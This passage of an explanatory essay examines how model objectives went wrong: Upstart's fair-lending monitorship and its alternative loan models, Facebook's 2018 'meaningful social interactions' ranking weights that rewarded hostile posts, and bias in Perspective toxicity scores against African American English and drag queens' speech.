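There is little public evidence on whether validators mostly find conceptual errors or gaps in documentation, because banks rarely publish their validation reports. Such evidence would help both supporters and critics of the new guidance. Orrick's description of how banks spent their money suggests that documentation received a lot of attention, but it doesn't include what the reviewers found.

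JPMorgan's reviewers noticed that people were copying data by hand, a procedural problem anyone can see without understanding credit derivatives, but they missed more serious problems. They did not find the wrong formula, although it may not have been there when they looked. They also accepted the belief that the old model overstated risk, which they could have tested by asking why a growing portfolio had suddenly become half as risky.

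## The fair-lending review of Upstart's loan model

Outside reviewers of Upstart, an online lender, identified a model that would probably have approved more Black applicants, but they couldn't make the company use one like it. JPMorgan's reviewers, by contrast, could have blocked a bad model but approved it. Upstart's objective was also less clearly misspecified than those in the earlier cases. Upstart and the reviewers eventually disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a racial gap.

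### What the model predicts

Upstart supplies the model for loans that banks and investors fund. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains how the model produces a decision. The model estimates the chance that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs the investor interest. A pricing program turns these estimates into an interest rate. If that rate is above every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart declines the applicant.

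The objective is therefore to predict accurately how much cash a loan will bring in, which is close to what investors want. Civil rights groups also care whether people who would repay can get a loan, whatever their race.

Lenders usually rely on credit history. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, estimated that 26 million Americans had none and another 19 million had a record too limited or too old to score. Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others to lack a score. Upstart, which launched in 2014, also considered education and employment data so that it could assess these applicants.

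Upstart compared its model with one it had built to imitate traditional lenders. The Upstart model approved 27% more applicants at interest rates 16% lower, with similar gains for every racial group tested. The CFPB published these results without replicating them. Girouard (2021), Upstart's chief executive, argued in written testimony to a House committee that accuracy helps borrowers because a lender that can identify the few who won't repay can approve more of the others. That may well be true, but as Relman Colfax pointed out in April 2021, every group can gain from a model while the gap between groups widens.

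### The same applicant from different colleges

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit, published a test of Upstart's website. According to KPBS (2020), the Center's staff posed as a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year and wanted $30,000 to refinance his student loans, and they changed only his college.

He would have paid $3,499 more over five years as a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than as a graduate of New York University (NYU), and $1,724 more as a graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students.

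Upstart replied that the Center had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, using one real person's credit report. It said that both the credit report and the model had changed in that time, and that these changes caused about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard graduate got a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants, and that no two real applicants would match on the model's roughly 1,500 variables. The Center denied that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during the test period.

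Even by Upstart's account, about half of the difference remained. The objection about matching is weak, because changing one input while holding the others fixed is a sensible way to measure its effect. But 26 quotes for one person can't show how Black applicants fare overall, or whether a person's college helps predict repayment.

Upstart's answers to a group of senators showed that it had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight groups, mainly by the average admission test scores of their incoming students. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. Lawyers at the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, knew of research showing racial gaps in these scores. They wrote to Upstart in July 2020 that the scores also had almost no relationship with later grades or graduation. They questioned this proxy using what they knew about education,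 without access to the model.

Upstart then stopped using test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. A college can count as Hispanic-serving under federal law with 25% Hispanic students, so many Hispanic-serving colleges would get no adjustment. Upstart said that the federal definitions would have covered too many institutions, including much of the University of California.

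### A monitor with access but no power to compel

In December 2020 Upstart and the two organisations appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm brought in machine-learning specialists and a statistician, Bernard Siskin. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay up to $1.75 million, whatever the monitor found, and to provide loan data and the model information needed for the tests. It gave the monitor the final say over its reports but barred it from publishing Upstart's specific test results.

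Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the organisations could not sue to enforce that promise. If Upstart refused, they could only end the agreement. They had agreed not to sue Upstart under anti-discrimination law while the agreement lasted, so ending it would free them to do so. In the banking regulators' terms, the monitor had the expertise and independence for effective challenge but not the standing to force a change.

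### The gap in approvals

US fair-lending law has traditionally covered "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. A court asks whether the practice has this effect, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also meet that need.

To look for an effect, the monitor estimated applicants' race and calculated

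approval ratio = share of Black applicants approved / share of White applicants approved

The monitor treated an approval-rate ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter if chance was an unlikely explanation. If a lender approves 50% of White applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.88. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness, because that would assume that the existing measures of it were justified and had no fairer substitute.

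The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The ratios for women and Hispanic applicants never fell below 0.90, and differences in interest rates were also too small to count as disparities. The monitor said that such a gap was common in credit models and did not by itself establish a violation. In a statement to National Mortgage News for *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval*, Upstart likewise called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity.

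The monitor also checked whether any input was useful mainly because it revealed an applicant's race, and found none. But a machine-learning model can combine harmless-looking inputs into something that reveals race, and the method could not examine those combinations. The tests also covered the model only after Upstart had dropped the admission scores, so they don't measure how much harm the old college groups had done.

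### Two models that are almost equally accurate

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that predicts nearly as well but leaves smaller gaps between groups. Such models can exist because there are many ways to make almost the same number of mistakes. In this invented example, 500 White and 500 Black applicants want loans, and 400 in each group would repay.

| | Most accurate model | Alternative |
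|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, out of 1,000 | 840 | 835 |
| White applicants approved | 400 | 385 |
| Black applicants approved | 340 | 370 |
| Approval ratio | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Approved applicants who default | 50 | 60 |

A developer who ranks models by accuracy will choose the first and may never learn that the second exists. But the half-point difference in accuracy may still matter. With the second model, the lender makes five more good loans but ten more bad ones, and a default usually costs a lender far more than a good loan earns.

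The monitor searched for real alternatives by trying many subsets of Upstart's existing inputs and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. It rejected most of the resulting models because they were too inaccurate or did not narrow the gap. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's model.

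| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on future versions and adopt any suitable alternative.

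Model 2 was essentially as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default, so most of its extra error may have come from predicting early repayment less accurately. Early repayment matters to an investor, but the borrower has still repaid the loan, so it is a weaker reason than default for denying someone a loan.

The profit figures are less reliable than they look because the monitor calculated them by assuming that Upstart's model was right about every borrower. Under that assumption, any model that disagrees with Upstart's will tend to look less profitable. The training data also included only approved applicants who had taken the loan, so no one knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The pneumonia researchers likewise did not know how their hospital patients would have done at home.

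### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart argued that an alternative model had to be as accurate as its own. Some lenders accept a loss of accuracy, for example up to 5% on a standard measure, but Upstart said its business depended on offering the most accurate predictions possible. Its funding came from lenders and investors who could take their money elsewhere. Upstart would have earned more in fees from either alternative, at least at first, so it was not objecting simply to protect its immediate revenue.

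The monitor replied that no one knows exactly how a model will perform after release. It measured how much the average error of Upstart's model varied across different parts of the data, about 10 points either way, and proposed accepting any alternative whose average error fell within that range. Upstart compared its model with the alternative on the same parts of the data and tested whether the difference in error was reliably above zero.

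These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five parts of the data, and an alternative is 5 points worse on each. The standard error of the first model's average, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 7 points, so the monitor's method accepts the alternative. Upstart's method rejects it, because it is worse every time. If *a* and *b* are the two models' errors, then

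Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

Some parts of the data are harder for both models, which makes the covariance large and the difference easy to measure precisely.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether the difference is big enough to matter. The monitor's range is not an ideal guide to that either, because it shrinks as the number of tests grows. With 15 parts instead of five, the range would have been about 5 points, which Model 2 only just meets, although the cost to investors would have been the same.

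The monitor had some direct evidence that small differences might not last. It trained simplified versions of the two kinds of model on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had chosen which inputs to remove using data that included the 2019 loans, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

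Relman Colfax's best argument was that Upstart's rule against any loss in performance would rarely let it adopt a model with smaller gaps between groups, however carefully it searched. Developers tune a model to score as well as possible on their chosen measure, so an alternative with smaller gaps will usually score slightly worse. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the four reports, warns that testing under such a rule could become "window-dressing".

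Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It began searching for alternatives whenever an approval ratio fell below 0.90 and developed a new search method that it considered more effective. It planned to use that method mainly for ratios below 0.80, citing the cost. It also offered a programme of lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, which the monitor and the two organisations declined to endorse. The monitor did not check Upstart's claims about its new approach.

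The specialists had shown that Upstart's objective included a choice about who bears the burden of uncertain predictions, but they could not show that the law required a different choice. Under the official commentary on the lending rules, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a fairer method, and the monitor accepted that a court might read this as Upstart did.

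### The law in late 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes the rule as reversing a nearly 50-year-old position despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the agency reasons that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics does not refer to a practice's effects. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, the type of remedy that Upstart had proposed.

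Courts may not accept the agency's reading. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule does not interpret the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers home loans. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

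States can also write their own disparate-impact rules, as New Jersey has. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious decisions. A search for alternative models uses estimates of race to compare them, but the resulting model need not use race to assess anyone.

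Lenders usually run these searches in private, so it is unclear how many still do. Even in 2024, Relman Colfax described practice as uneven. In 2023 a senior CFPB official called rigorous searches a critical part of complying with the law, but lenders now have much less reason to expect a federal examiner to ask for one. The rule also weakens agreements like Upstart's, which relied on the threat of a lawsuit under the same Act.

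## Facebook's 2018 ranking formula

Upstart would not adopt a less accurate model to narrow a racial gap. Facebook's managers similarly refused some changes to the news feed that might lower the company's measure of success, even while its own researchers were questioning that measure.

The News Feed is the list of posts people see when they open Facebook. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would rank posts to encourage contact between friends and family. He said people would spend less time on the site but get more from it, citing research that passive viewing was bad for well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report from internal documents that his staff were also responding to a fall in comments, likes and reshares throughout 2017, and feared that people would eventually stop using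 the site.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress more than 1,300 such documents, and journalists later obtained them. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists those that the website Gizmodo has published.

### How Facebook scored a post

The construct was the well-being people get from contact with others. The proxy was a count of "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieces the formula together from Facebook's public descriptions and the leaked documents. In simplified form, each post's score for a particular user is

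score = *a* × Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability that the user will respond in a given way, such as by liking or commenting on the post, *w*ᵢ is the number of points for that response, and *a* depends on how close the user is to the person who posted. The feed shows posts roughly in order of score. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities, but employees chose the point values. If comments were a poor measure of what people valued, the feed could be bad even if the model predicted every comment correctly.

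In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz gives the launch weights from an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15 (Hagey and Horwitz give 30). A "significant" comment, message or reshare, roughly one with at least five different words, was worth 30. Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the people interacting shared only a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

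Employees settled these weights in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what they valued. Many people surveyed cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words attached was worth 30 likes.

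Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The weights gave a five-word insult the same value as a five-word message of sympathy.

### Two invented posts

Suppose a clinic posts its flu vaccination times, and a political page posts an attack on people who refuse the vaccine. The table shows the responses the model predicts from every 1,000 people who see each post.

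| Response | Points each | Clinic's post | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Total responses | | 125 | 110 |
| Total points | | 350 | 1,180 |

The clinic's post gets more responses, but the attack scores more than three times as high. About three-quarters of the attack's points come from comments, which count the same whether the commenters agree with the post, object to it or insult each other. Even if all the responses to the attack were between strangers and all those to the clinic's post were between friends, the attack would still score slightly higher, with 354 points to 350.

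### What publishers and political parties noticed

Some employees had suspected a problem before the 2018 change. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that Facebook made emoji reactions worth five likes in 2017. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

Facebook tested the new formula at three strengths on some users before launch. It worked by the measures managers watched most closely. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had become worse.

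That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many criticising the post or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals and self-care did much less well. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, so he had a commercial reason to object. But his staff also read the comments and could see that people were arguing, which Facebook's formula didn't measure because it only counted the comments.

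Facebook's data scientists then investigated, and in November 2018 one of them found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed to other popular publishers. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their audiences. Members of the company's integrity team, which works on the quality and trustworthiness of posts, also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

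Political parties had noticed the same incentive. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they used them despite trying not to. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

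An outside analysis only partly supports the Polish account. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, studied party pages, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). After 2018, negative posts were more likely to receive many shares, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost an election. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski studied only official pages, and much of the parties' campaigning happened elsewhere.

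The far-right Confederation party had no complaint about Facebook's system. Its social media chief called it a "hate algorithm" but said his party was good at emotional messages. Like JPMorgan's traders, the party had little reason to challenge a model whose results suited it.

### Which corrections Facebook accepted

The integrity team proposed several corrections over the next two years. Facebook adopted some of them, often after first refusing.

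| Date | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Lower the ranking of posts with unusually many angry reactions | Facebook introduced a way to do this, with unknown effects |
| Second half of 2019 | Cut the weights of several emoji reactions, including the angry one | Managers rejected a worldwide change |
| Spring 2020 | Stop boosting civic and health posts for predicted responses further down a chain of reshares | Facebook agreed |
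| April 2020 | Extend that change to other posts | Zuckerberg declined to do so broadly |
| September 2020 | Give the angry reaction no weight | Facebook agreed |

The proposals about reshares concerned a prediction called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it after others had reshared it. In early tests, reducing its role for civic and health posts reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team that presented the wider proposal, wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

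Managers thus judged a correction to MSI by its effect on MSI. A developer who judged a repaired pneumonia model by its held-out score would likewise reject the repair. Managers had good reason to care whether people kept using the site, but they needed another measure to decide whether the extra comments were good for anyone.

Merrill and Oremus report that the 2019 proposal depended on senior managers accepting different values for different emotions. Some employees defended anger as a basic human feeling, and one pointed out that posts that provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. These are reasonable objections to suppressing angry posts, but they don't justify having counted an angry reaction for more than a like.

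Further research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook first cut all emoji reactions to 1.5 points, then cut the angry one to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. The company made other changes in the same round, including no longer counting single-character comments, so the improvement may not be due entirely to cutting the angry reaction to zero.

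In the invented example, this cut removes at most 200 points from the political attack, which still scores higher, 980 to 350. Angry reactions were also rare. Users clicked the angry emoji 429 million times a week and the like button 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have been worth only about 3% as much as likes, though they mattered more on posts that attracted many of them.

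Comments were probably a larger part of the problem. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but left the comment weight high. He suggests this may have helped divisive posts even more, though he could not confirm it.

Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down the feed by halving their scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top even after Facebook halved their scores.

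In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Later changes affected news more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to other pages rose. Low-quality sources lost the most, but they gained the most when Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed course in 2025.

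### Facebook's explanation

Lars Backstrom, the vice president for feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. He also said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. He thus conceded much of what the company's researchers had argued, at least for political posts.

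A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 formula was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in ranking, and that considerable research had gone into it. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, replied for the company to the newspaper's whole series in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021). He accused the journalists of "cherry-picking" and denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes do more harm than good, so turning one down doesn't mean ignoring the research behind it. That is a fair general point, and the record of accepted changes supports it. But Clegg gave no evidence about the ranking formula, or about the harm the rejected fixes would have done.

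Other spokespeople said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that polarisation had not risen everywhere Facebook was popular. They were answering a stronger claim than the one in the internal memos, which was that the formula rewarded hostile posts.

Narayanan later took a harsher view. He testified in a New Mexico court that Meta used the term "meaningful social interactions" to track engagement and that this misled users, according to MLex's *For Meta, ‘meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*.

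### Does engagement ranking favour hostile posts?

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues which found that toxic content causes people to engage more. Ranking can then spread toxic posts further. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* describes a study in which Twitter's algorithm amplified emotional posts, especially angry ones. In a controlled experiment, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining engagement rewards with personalised ranking increased audiences' polarisation and their consumption of extreme content.

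The evidence about the 2018 change itself is weaker, because it compares Facebook before and after. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes one of the better comparisons, in which engagement with local Republican parties' pages rose by autumn 2018 on Facebook but not on Twitter. This makes a general change in political mood a less likely explanation, but the researchers said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Nieman Lab reports that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but adds that this might have happened anyway.

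### Experiments on what feeds do to people

A feed can be full of hostile posts without changing its readers' opinions. In 2023, academics working with Meta published experiments on this from around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one in which researchers cut the posts that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. The users saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party). Stray and colleagues report that other experiments in the series, which put people on a chronological feed or removed reshared posts, also found no effect on polarisation.

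These results count against the idea that a few months of a different feed make people much less hostile. They are weaker evidence about the 2018 change, because none of the experiments compared the new formula with the one it replaced, and Facebook had already cut several of the weights its researchers had criticised by the time of the election. The experiments also changed what individual users saw while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else. If the formula caused harm by changing what Peretti's staff and the Polish parties chose to post, people in both the treatment and control groups would have seen the results. Comparing the groups would not reveal that harm, either in these experiments or in Facebook's own tests before launch.

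Facebook may have had better evidence. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal documents about a 2018 ranking "holdout", which usually means a group of users whom a company keeps on the old version. Comparing that group with other users would still have missed changes in what publishers posted.

Switching off a feed algorithm may also not undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. Moving people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Moving others from an algorithmic to a chronological feed had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following the activists the algorithm had shown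 them. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook tested only this second switch. But neither switch on X changed affective polarisation, so the asymmetry can't explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect on it.

Experiments that target hostile posts directly have found small effects. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), used a browser extension to show some X users fewer posts expressing hostility towards political opponents, and other users more. Those who saw fewer reported about 5 points less anger while reading their feeds, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. These differences in emotion did not last beyond the experiment. Stray and colleagues report that showing fewer hostile posts also reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other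 one by 2.1 points out of 100. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how much people used X.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger test of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives, whose changes included promoting posts likely to bridge political divides, demoting toxic posts and adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap in feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 points a year. Users also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

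The researchers could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and they did not test Facebook's 2018 weights. But their results are relevant to Zuckerberg's concern. With the alternative rankings, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook but 19 more on X.

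## Toxicity scores that misread dialect and drag queens' speech

Some of the alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested demoted toxic posts, which requires software that can recognise them. One widely used tool is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. A website sends it a comment and gets back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and later reported 500 million requests a day, according to the trade site SalesTechStar.

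### What the score predicts

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe Jigsaw's early models, which they helped develop, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The training data were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Raters marked a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

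Perspective's label is the share of raters who call a comment toxic. If 6 out of 10 do, the label is 0.6, as *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains. The model therefore estimates

score(*text*) = E[share of raters who call it toxic | *text*]

Toxicity scores are meant to measure the harm a comment does in the conversation where someone posts it, which depends on who is speaking to whom. The raters saw only the text, so their labels record how strangers react to an isolated sentence.

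The score also depends on which raters Jigsaw uses. Suppose 10% of people in the author's community would call a comment toxic, as would 80% of everyone else. The label would be 0.73 if community members made up a tenth of the raters, and 0.45 if they made up half. A site that deletes everything above 0.7 would remove the comment only in the first case. A model trained on either set of labels could pass a held-out test, because the same pool of raters would also have labelled the test comments.

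### The errors that users found

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* says that Jigsaw's model did well on test data and that the developers then audited the raters' labels for systematic errors, before users had reported any problems. Users still found that harmless comments received high toxicity scores if they mentioned race, religion or sexuality. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017, including 0.66 for "I am a gay woman", 0.77 for "I am a white woman" and 0.85 for "I am a black woman".

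Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of training comments, which included too few harmless uses of the word "gay". The word appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, these figures imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Raters had mostly labeled them correctly, so an audit of the labels could not have revealed the problem.

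This explanation works less well for "black", which was only slightly more common in toxic comments (0.7%) than overall (0.6%). Length may have contributed, because toxic comments tended to be short, and so were the sentences users typed.

The developers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. To measure the effect, they wrote sentence templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and filled them with identity terms, which gave 77,000 test sentences. They then calculated

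Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the model wrongly flags, and FPRₜ is the same share for sentences containing the term *t*. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, or by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it slightly.

The repair barely lowered the AUC on ordinary held-out comments, from 0.960 to 0.959, but a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to make it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* reports that Perspective had improved greatly by 2020.

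Dixon and colleagues also note that a biased score doesn't always lead to unfair treatment. If a site uses the score to decide which comments moderators read first, harmless comments containing "gay" may even appear sooner. This is a fair defence of some uses, but it doesn't apply to sites that automatically remove high-scoring comments.

### African American English

The template test could detect bias only for the 51 identity terms that the developers had listed. Someone who didn't know African American English would have had little reason to test the phrase "his ass", which speakers can use to mean simply "him". The linguist Arthur Spears had described such usage in 1998.

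Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, entered pairs of equivalent phrases from Spears's work into Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while a version with a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves scored 90%.

They also studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had rated, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. Among tweets that raters had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of White users.

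The classifier's overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because raters had called most of those tweets offensive and a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels. A developer who compared accuracy by dialect would have concluded that the model served Black users better.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in all five Twitter datasets they tested. Davidson, a sociologist, and Weber had helped create one of those datasets, the smaller of the two that Sap and colleagues used.

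The evidence has two weaknesses. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, and acknowledge that testing this would take a deep understanding of social norms. The gap also depends heavily on the sample. Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with African American English in the smaller collection, whose creators searched for terms from a hate-speech database, but only 0.06 in randomly chosen tweets. The average effect on everyday posts may therefore be small, even though the score is badly wrong for particular phrases.

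### Changing what the raters know

Sap and colleagues then tested whether the rating task itself was part of the problem. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, one saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and one saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

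| Information given to raters | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the rater. The wording of the question had a larger effect than the added information. Without any added information, raters answered "yes" 15.6 percentage points more often when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone than when asked whether it offended them. A developer who chooses between these questions is therefore choosing the model's objective, even if the choice may look like a detail of data collection.

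The experiment probably overstates the effect of knowing the dialect alone, because the instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless in African American English, which nearly gave them the answer. Sap and colleagues add that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three-quarters of them were White. The experiment also did not test how a model trained on the new ratings would behave.

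Telling raters the dialect of every comment would also require software to guess it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that detecting dialect from text is difficult and contested, and that it can amount to guessing someone's race.

Another remedy is to recruit different raters. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) says that people who don't speak African American English are overrepresented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where researchers hire raters, but it also cites evidence that expert raters and crowdworkers have similar biases. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and other colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that raters' race made no difference to how they rated posts in African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the study as finding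 that raters with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Matching raters to authors by race may therefore achieve less than the invented example suggests, unless the raters also know the dialect and how people use it.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

InternetLab, a law and technology research centre in São Paulo, ran tweets by prominent US drag queens through Perspective and compared their scores with those of other accounts. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) reports that a significant number of the drag queens had higher toxicity scores than white nationalists.

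The researchers drew on studies of how LGBTQ people talk to each other. In one common habit, which linguists call "mock impoliteness", friends trade insults that they don't take seriously. This can express closeness, and it helps people practise coping with hostility from outsiders. In Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020), Eduard Fosch Villaronga gives the example of "bitch", which drag queens often use as a term of endearment. A rater who sees the word in an isolated tweet can't tell whether it is meant affectionately.

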